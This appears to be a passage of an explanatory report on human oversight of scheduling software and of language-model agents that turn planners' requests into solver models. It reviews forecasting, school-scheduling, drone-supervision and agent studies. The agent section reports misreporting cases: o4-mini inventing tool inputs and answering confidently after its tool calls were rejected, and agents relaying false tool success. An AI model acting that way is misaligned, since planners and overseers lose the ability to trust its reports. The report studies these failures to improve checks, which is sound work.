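A price can also mislead if the model leaves out part of the cost of breaking a constraint. If the castings supplier charges 60 euros for each casting the plant fails to buy, dropping the minimum saves 8,000 euros but adds 12,000 in charges. Some supplier agreements at DeJans's company included unwritten understandings, which a planner would have had to remember.

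### A menu of near-best plans

Planners hesitated over the first plan, which was optimal in the model. One noticed a troublesome changeover, and another pointed out that the plan relied on an unreliable supplier to increase its output smoothly. The team then had the solver return several plans with nearly the same profit but different changeovers, suppliers or regional splits. The third-best plan reduced margin by 0.3% but avoided the troublesome changeover.

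If the best plan earned a margin of 10 million euros, 0.3% would be 30,000 euros. A planner would then only have to judge whether the changeover was likely to cause more than 30,000 euros of trouble, which is much easier than judging a whole plan.

The team also changed the model's goals. Planners had always avoided large month-to-month swings in production, but the model had maximized profit regardless of them. The new version first found the highest profit, then chose the plan with the smallest swings among those that came close to it. The software solved the model again overnight under many combinations of penalties, demand targets and other settings, so planners could compare the results the next day.

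Over two years, according to DeJans, the system allowed the manufacturer to make more than 40,000 extra units a year and raised profits by almost 400 million dollars. Planning took hours instead of weeks. These figures are approximate and come from one person who worked on the project, and there was no comparison group. The article gives DeJans's affiliation as Gurobi, a company that sells solvers, although its biographical note says Amazon. The manufacturer introduced the solver and the planners' new options in one project, so much of the gain may have come from replacing disconnected spreadsheets with a single model. DeJans doesn't report how often planners accepted a plan or missed a flaw.

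### Choosing school hours in San Francisco

A project in San Francisco's public schools also offered people many good schedules instead of one. It followed a failure in Boston, where researchers had used an algorithm to propose new school start times. The school committee approved them unanimously, but parents and others objected so strongly that the district shelved the plan two weeks later, according to UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) attributes the failure to people feeling excluded from the process.

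San Francisco had 133 schools to schedule and eventually used three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, which allow about 3 × 10^63 timetables. The researchers used a simpler estimate of bus costs than in Boston, which cut the time to produce a schedule from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. They narrowed the possible timetables to a few thousand good ones and built a spreadsheet where officials could tick the constraints they cared about and see the best remaining options.

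*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports that the district changed the hours of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than 5 million dollars a year on transport. In a later survey of elementary-school families and staff, a majority approved of the changes, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

This is good evidence that officials can use such a tool to reach a decision, but weaker evidence that the tool is why San Francisco succeeded where Boston failed. A new state law required later start times, and the schools were teaching online when the planning began, so families' routines had already been disrupted. The savings are measured against the old timetable, so they don't show whether the officials chose better than the solver would have alone.

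People's approval depended heavily on the hours they got. *Surprise?* (2023), a student's analysis of 6,304 survey responses, found an average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5. The average was 4.09 among parents who got their first choice, 2.73 for those given their second, and 1.84 for those given their third. A factory shift supervisor may similarly approve of a schedule because it suits their shift, so wide approval doesn't prove that the schedule is sound.

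### Editing an algorithm's forecasts

Experiments on forecasting show more clearly that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how well 20 students had done on a maths test, ranked from 0 to 100. People could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 points on average. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20.

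How much people could adjust the model hardly mattered, as long as they could adjust it at all. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change it, compared with about 71% when they could adjust it by 10 or 5 points and 68% when they could adjust it by only 2.

In a third experiment, people made ten forecasts, saw how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more:

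| Method chosen for the second round | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 points |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.25 points |
| Model, with changes of up to 10 points | 17.90 points |
| Model, unchanged | 18.20 points |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, so small edits neither helped nor hurt much. Unlimited edits made the forecasts worse. People chose their own method, which could have affected these averages, but people randomly offered limited edits also did better than those offered unlimited edits.

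Allowing edits therefore improved results mainly because more people chose to use the model. As a rough illustration, suppose 32% of people use the unchanged model and the rest rely on their own judgment. With the errors in the table, their average error is 0.32 × 18.20 + 0.68 × 24.50 = 22.5 points. If limited editing raises the model's share to 76%, the average falls to 0.76 × 17.90 + 0.24 × 24.50 = 19.5. There is no such gain if everyone already has to start from the model, as in a plant where the software produces every schedule. Editing then helps only if the planners' changes make the schedules better.

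The model also used all the information that people had about the students, so people had no extra information, as a planner who hears of a late delivery would. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes may help when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. In the three-job example, a one-hour limit on moving jobs would block the correction, because job A has to start three hours earlier. A plant that limits edits should at least let planners enter new information and run the scheduler again.

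### Asking for a reason

A plant could instead allow any change but make planners justify it. *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (Goodwin, 2000) tested three ways to stop people from making unnecessary changes to reliable forecasts. The first kept the statistical forecast unless people explicitly asked to change it, and the second required them to record a reason for each change. Both led people to make better use of the forecasts and improved accuracy. The third, which asked people for an adjustment to the forecast instead of a new forecast, was less successful.

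A planner who knows that the castings arrive on Thursday should find it easier to record a reason for changing the schedule than one who merely dislikes the sequence. The plant could also use the reasons to learn why planners keep making the same change, which an edit log doesn't show.

But asking for reasons only when planners change a schedule makes accepting it the easier choice. A busy planner with a real but vague concern might let a flawed schedule through to avoid the extra work. Goodwin's result suggests that asking for reasons can still do more good than harm in forecasting, where a reason is often a single event such as a sales promotion. A factory could even out the effort by also asking planners to name one thing they checked before accepting a schedule, though they might soon start giving the same answer every time.

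### Guiding a scheduler of unmanned vehicles

The closest experiments on changing a scheduler's goals come from military simulations. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues had 30 people, mostly students, supervise four unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Software proposed which vehicle should do which task, and participants accepted, rejected or modified its schedules.

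Ten people worked with fixed goals, ten could choose one of five goals at a time, such as searching a large area or saving fuel, and ten could select any combination of the five. Each person ran two 20-minute missions, and the orders changed every five minutes in one of them.

People who could combine goals were the most confident and rated their own performance highest. They also answered more questions about the mission correctly than the other groups. But the three groups did not differ clearly in the area they searched, the targets they found and tracked, or the number of hostile targets they destroyed. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

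The one-goal group changed goals an average of 28.3 times per mission, against 12.4 for the group that could combine goals. The one-goal group found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders put searching first. But three of its members destroyed a target when the orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If all 30 people had been equally likely to make this mistake, the chance of all three cases being in that group would have been about 3%. An awkward control may therefore itself cause errors, perhaps because people have to keep switching it.

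In an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, described by Clare and colleagues, six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft. They rated the version of the planning system that gave them the most control over the goals highest, and trusted its plans more. Yet a version without that control produced the best plans, judged by mission time and the value of the targets. The participants later said they had also considered other factors, such as risk, so their plans may have been better by their own standards. Similarly, a planner's correction for late material can look worse in the system's records even when the correction is sensible.

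Changing the schedule too often can also do harm. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that operators who ignored the software's prompts to consider a new plan, and instead replanned rapidly themselves, increased their own workload and made the vehicles less effective. Factory planners usually have more time than these operators did, but frequent replanning could still disrupt work, since workers may already have fetched tools for a job that the new schedule moves to tomorrow.

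### Acceptance without better judgement

These studies partly support the worry that control makes people accept a system without helping them judge it. In the vehicle experiment, more control raised confidence but did not clearly improve the mission. In the forecasting experiments, people who had been able to edit the model later rated it more highly relative to themselves. In the next round, 30% of them chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to edit it. Their trust in the model was justified, but editing might have made a bad model more acceptable too.

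Azani and colleagues describe a case study by Fildes and Goodwin (2021) in which managers kept using a forecasting system that performed poorly, apparently because they could overwrite its suggestions. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment advice, found that clients were more willing to follow an AI's advice when a human adviser was involved, especially on riskier investments, although the adviser did not improve the quality of the advice. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that the clients benefited because the advice was good.

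Whether higher acceptance helps a factory depends on how much missed flaws cost. Suppose that 20 of 100 schedules are flawed and that any change to a flawed schedule repairs it. A planner who can't tell which schedules are flawed changes 40% of the flawed ones and 40% of the sound ones. New editing tools then make the planner more comfortable with the system, and both rates fall to 20%. Needless changes fall from 32 to 16, but missed flaws rise from 12 to 16. If each needless change costs 500 euros, the plant saves 8,000 euros on those changes, but it loses money overall if each missed flaw costs more than 2,000 euros.

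Control over the schedule can improve planners' judgement when it shows them something they didn't know, such as what an old contract costs or how little is lost by avoiding a changeover. This is probably why DeJans's tools were useful, although the case can't prove it. An approve button alone shows planners nothing new, but it can still work when people can recognise a flaw at a glance, as the nurses and doctors in the earlier maternity-ward experiment usually did when they saw one assignment at a time.

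A plant can also try to change directly how much its planners trust the scheduler. In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, people who often played computer games tended to trust the scheduler too much. Among them, those prompted to trust it less performed 10% better than those prompted to trust it more. The same prompt could hurt the performance of planners who already override the schedule too often, so a plant should first find out whether its planners trust the schedule too much or too little.

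### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include some scheduling systems, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically.

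A reject button alone would therefore probably not satisfy Article 14. But the article sets no limit on how many flaws people may miss, and a planner who is aware of automation bias may still have no way to know about a late delivery. Article 26 also requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A planner who has to approve schedules without time to read them arguably lacks that support.

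Most machine sequencing, such as deciding which job runs first on a lathe, is unlikely to count as high-risk under the Act. The Act lists AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour, personal traits or characteristics as high-risk, so a system that gives urgent jobs to the workers it rates as fastest would plausibly qualify. It is less clear whether assigning welders by their certificates would. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. Sequencing software could also be high-risk if it served as a safety component of a machine. A simple rule written by people, such as earliest due date first, would probably not count as AI.

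The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on listed uses, including task allocation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these rules until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as machinery until 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies can find the date that applies to them in the current consolidated text. The original Act covers most high-risk systems already in use on the start date only if their design later changes significantly, so a major update could bring an old staff-scheduling system under the Act.

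## What changes when a language model stands between the planner and the solver?

A planner who hears about a late delivery normally has to find the right field, enter a date and run the solver again, or move the bars on the schedule by hand. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now make the correction from a plain sentence. This could remove one of the main reasons missing constraints don't get added. But the planner then has to trust the model's translation of that sentence as well as the schedule, and the solver can't detect a wrong translation.

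### From a sentence to a schedule

An agent is a language model that can call other programs, known as tools, and use what they return. In the earlier three-job example, the system proposes the order B, A, C, but B's material arrives only at hour 2. With an agent, the correction takes five steps:

1. The planner types that B's material won't arrive until hour 2.
2. The agent changes B's earliest start from hour 0 to hour 2 in the scheduling model, which holds the jobs, constraints and goals that the solver works from.
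3. The agent calls the solver, which returns A, B, C.
4. A separate program, the checker, tests whether this schedule meets every constraint in the model.
5. The agent tells the planner that A now runs first and that no job is late.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type for planning a family's afternoon. Language models translate the user's words into formal goals and questions, ordinary planning software does the calculations, and another language model puts the answer into words. For example, the request "never bring kids shopping" becomes a rule that the children are never at the store.

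A language model could instead write the schedule itself, by reading the list of jobs and replying with a sequence. It might always schedule three jobs correctly, but nothing guarantees that a sequence of three hundred satisfies the constraints. Someone would have to check it for double-booked machines and jobs that start too early. A solver rules out those mistakes as long as the optimization model is correct, so the main worry with an agent is whether it gave the solver the right problem.

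### A valid schedule for the wrong problem

Suppose the planner types "B is two hours late", and the agent moves B's due date from hour 5 to hour 7, as if B were allowed to finish two hours later. The solver can now return the sequence C, B, A, which finishes C at hour 4, B at hour 7 and A at hour 9. The checker finds no late jobs because it uses the same altered due date. B is still two hours late against its original due date, even though the planner knew about the delivery and reported it.

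*SemOPT* (2026) separates syntactic errors, where the program crashes or the solver finds no solution, from semantic errors, where the program runs but doesn't match the request. *OptArgus* (2026) gives examples of the second kind, such as a goal with its sign reversed or an exact requirement weakened to "at most". If a contract requires exactly 500 castings and the program allows at most 500, the solver may return a plan that buys none.

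A wrong model can also give the right answer by luck. If the agent makes B start at exactly hour 2, instead of no earlier than hour 2, the solver still returns A, B, C. The mistake shows up only later, for instance when the machine is down until hour 3 and the solver reports that no schedule is possible. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) found four such cases among 359 generated models, so they may be rare.

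Studies disagree about how often language models make silent errors, where the program runs but is wrong. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that in one set of tests the solver could run 91.1% of the models DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, but only 0.5% were correct. Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, found that most failures were obvious. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro written descriptions of six scheduling problems, such as a bottling line and an injection-moulding plant, and ran each resulting program once. A single direct request produced a correct program 14.8% of the time. Splitting the work between agents that could look up the solver's documentation raised this to 59.3%.

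Of the 104 programs that failed, 89 stopped with an error or gave no usable output. The researchers then corrected the coding mistakes but left the constraints and goals as the language models had written them:

| Result | As written | After fixing only the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched the best known result | 58 | 121 |
| Gave a worse or impossible result | 1 | 8 |
| Found no solution | 14 | 27 |
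| Crashed or gave no usable result | 89 | 6 |

Better code mostly helped, but it also let some hidden mistakes through. Among the programs that gave a usable result, the number with wrong results rose from 1 of 59 to 8 of 129. These numbers are small, and all eight wrong results came from the two most complicated problems.

Automatic checks can find some silent errors. The survey describes ReLoop, which changes a number in a constraint and tests whether the best result changes too. If the result stays the same, the constraint may be missing from the model. But in *ORSMT* (2026), ReLoop had passed 1,090 of the 1,114 outputs that a stricter check rejected because they allowed extra decisions.

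Checks of this kind cannot settle what an ambiguous request meant. *OptiLoop* (2026) found that some descriptions had several reasonable readings, and that choosing between them could require asking the person. "Rush job B" might mean that B should run first, that its due date is earlier, or that it matters more than other jobs if something has to be late.

### When a tool reports success but does nothing

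An agent may understand the request and still fail because a tool doesn't work. For instance, the tool might save B's new start time to a copy of the model while the solver keeps using the original. If the tool reports success, the agent will probably tell the planner that the schedule allows for the late delivery.

In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) tested silent faults in a simulated factory that puts wooden blocks on plates. Agents using the language model Gemma 4 operated the machines directly instead of scheduling them. In one test, an assembly machine reported that it had inserted blocks when it hadn't. In another, a conveyor reported moving a plate that hadn't moved.

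The researchers ran each test ten times with three arrangements of agents:

| Arrangement | Solved the assembly fault | Solved the conveyor fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent directs the others | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agents pass work to each other | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| One agent runs everything | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The agents could recover because the simulation gave them other evidence, such as the result of a quality inspection. The single agent's solve rate for the conveyor fault fell from four in ten to two in ten when it no longer had a regularly updated record of where everything was, although there were too few runs to establish the size of the effect. A scheduling agent could get similar evidence by reading B's start time back from the model that the solver used.

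### Eight requests to APEX

*APEX* (Grumbach and Görlitz, 2026) reports the most direct test of an agent in production scheduling. The scheduling system, also called APEX, has its own search methods, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra translated requests into changes to the system's model. The test used a synthetic factory with six jobs, each with two operations, and two machines for each operation.

The researchers wrote eight requests. One was to close a machine for the first 40 minutes, another was to fix an operation to a particular machine and time, and a third was to find out how the schedule would change if a machine were down for an hour. GPT-6 Astra handled each request three times, in a new session each time, and all 24 sessions passed. The typical session took 44.5 seconds, including less than 0.02 seconds for the solver's search.

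These results are more convincing than a count of valid schedules because an independent program also checked the saved models and the record of the agent's actions. A session passed only if the agent had made the intended change, left unrelated data alone, and given the response the request required. When the request was for an earlier due date, for example, the agent had to keep the date as a preference rather than make it a strict deadline.

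But the requests were precise, and the researchers already knew them when they wrote the agent's instructions. One request put production cost first and total time second. The resulting schedule cut the cost from 30 units to 12 but raised the total time from 80 minutes to 150. A real planner might just type "keep costs down" without wanting a schedule that takes nearly twice as long.

No human planner took part, so the test can't show whether people would catch a misread request. Grumbach and Görlitz work for Qunevo, a German company that sells such software, and so have an interest in a good result. The 24 sessions were not independent, because they repeated only eight requests. Even if they had been, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%.

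In a second experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to write code for a goal and a constraint that APEX didn't have. All six programs it submitted passed independent tests, but a seventh attempt ran out of time. An agent may therefore be able to add a constraint even when the scheduling system has no field for it.

Grumbach and Görlitz recommend that companies treat approving a schedule and approving a change to the model as separate decisions. Unlike a bad schedule, which affects one planning run, a bad rule can affect every later run. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes a laboratory system that works this way. If a request is impossible, the agent proposes a change to the model and asks the user to approve it before trying again.

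The planner also has little to check when approving the change. Reading "B: due date changed from hour 5 to hour 7" takes a few seconds, while a full check of sixty jobs took 50 minutes in the earlier example. The software should take this line from the saved model, because the agent's description could repeat its misunderstanding or describe a change that never happened.

### Wrong answers from tools that worked

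An agent can give a wrong answer even when its tools work and the request is clear. Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues from the University of Michigan and General Motors tested six language models on data from ultrasonic metal welding, which joins parts by vibrating them together (*Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, 2026). They asked questions about batches of welds, such as which of eight came from the most worn tool. The agents had to look up the results of existing monitoring software and compare them.

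| Language model | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 18 of 18 each |
| o4-mini | 17 of 18 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 of 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 of 18 |

The researchers then repeated four of the six tasks and traced each wrong answer through the agent's log. They found 15 failures in 72 attempts. In ten of these, the agent never looked up the weld that decided the answer. In four, it had the right value but still chose the wrong weld. In the last, o4-mini invented inputs for a tool and gave an answer even though the tool had rejected seven of its eight calls.

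Nine of the 15 wrong answers were the first weld on the list. In each case, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini had loaded all eight welds before reading any results, but the tools kept only the last weld loaded. Ajenifujah and colleagues point out that a technician would have no reason to question such an answer, because it is a real weld and looks like the result of a comparison.

The design of the tools probably caused much of the problem. When the researchers made GPT-4.1 call one tool at a time, its score rose from 25 of 60 to 60 of 60. A short ordinary program could also have answered every question exactly. A company could therefore use such programs for routine questions and keep the language model for unusual ones.

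The study didn't involve scheduling, but planners ask similar questions, such as which of forty orders is most likely to be late. An agent that checks only some of the orders can still name one and give a sensible reason. The log would show which orders the agent skipped, but a busy planner is unlikely to read it unless the answer looks wrong.

### Do people notice a bad plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how well people supervise an agent. The 248 participants worked with one on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging money, booking flights and setting alarms. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent as it worked, some could do both and some neither.

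Three of the six original plans were flawed, but most people trusted those three. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted each flawed plan. Being able to edit the plans didn't help people judge them. In all four groups, people's trust matched a plan's quality about 50% of the time, the score someone would get by trusting all six original plans.

Editing improved one flawed plan but made the good plans worse. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions in one step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. Nobody who had to use the original plan got a correct result, but 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. In the alarm task, where the original plan was sound, letting people edit it lowered the success rate from about 92% to 78%. Correcting the agent as it worked helped more clearly with a travel booking, where the agent often chose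 an itinerary that didn't match the request.

The flaw in the currency plan partly concerned the software's format, which people had learned about in a short tutorial. A factory planner would know the work much better than they did. But a planner may also have to judge whether an agent has put a sensible request into a form the solver will handle correctly, and shop-floor experience may not help much with that.

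People were better at telling good software from bad in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Thirty people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Plans from a classical planning program were always correct, while half of those from the language model GPT-4o were wrong. Before hearing whether the plan was right, people rated their trust in the classical program at 5.68 on a 7-point scale and in GPT-4o at 3.97, a statistically significant difference.

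Adding explanations to GPT-4o's plans raised correct judgements from 1.52 to 1.76 out of 2 on average, but didn't clearly change trust. The comparison wasn't fair, because people who saw explanations had read whether the plan was correct before they judged it, and the others hadn't. When people could ask GPT-4o to revise its plan, trust rose slightly and correct judgements fell slightly. Both changes could be due to chance, but Chen and colleagues suspect that some people assumed the revision had fixed the plan.

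In both experiments, the language model wrote the plan. Fouilhé and colleagues instead used planning software separate from the language model, and tested 131 people recruited online. Half asked questions in their own words or picked ones that a language model suggested, and half chose from a fixed list and got standard answers. People with the language model found the help more useful, but their plans scored an average of 20.8 out of a possible 27, compared with 20.5 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

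The language model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly. Most of its mistakes were fairly harmless, such as asking for an unnecessary clarification. But the researchers had switched off the part that turns a new request into a formal goal, so that everyone would work on the same problem. The study therefore didn't test the step where an agent could give the solver the wrong constraint.

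### Better models and rarer errors

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, and He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo. Much better models now exist, so we can infer little about current agents from the error rates in these experiments. People may still have difficulty spotting plausible mistakes as models improve, because that difficulty depends partly on the people.

Better models probably make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to notice. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared how well people catch errors from older and newer models. An agent can often fix a crash by reading the error message, but misreading a request produces no such message. A better model may also make a mistake sound more convincing, and planners may check less when errors are rare.

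Suppose an older agent gets 20 of 100 requests wrong. Sixteen of these errors cause a crash or an absurd schedule, and four produce a plausible schedule. The planner catches all the obvious errors and half of the plausible ones, so two get through. A newer agent makes only five errors, two obvious and three plausible. If the planner now catches one in ten of the plausible errors, 2.7 get through on average, and the plant is slightly worse off despite having a much better agent. If the planner still caught half, 1.5 would get through, so the result depends on how much the planner's checking changes.

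Some evidence also counts against the inference. *FrontierOR* (2026) tested language models on large optimisation problems. Wrongly specified constraints were the largest group of errors for Claude Opus 4.6, but for Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the largest group was implementation errors, such as undefined variables, which are more likely to cause a visible failure. Better language models might also ask about ambiguous requests more often, or check the saved optimisation model against the planner's words before running the solver.

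To test the inference, researchers could give an older and a newer agent the same few thousand requests from real planners and collect the ones that each agent misread. They could then plant these errors among correct results and ask planners to accept or reject each result. If planners saw equally many errors from each agent but missed more of the newer agent's, those errors would be harder to notice. The researchers could also test whether rarity itself makes planners check less by showing two groups the same errors, in one result out of ten for the first group and one out of fifty for the second. If 50 planners in the second group each reviewed 200 results, they would see 200 errors in total. Showing half of each group the exact line that the agent had changed in the model would test whether that small check is enough to catch the errors.
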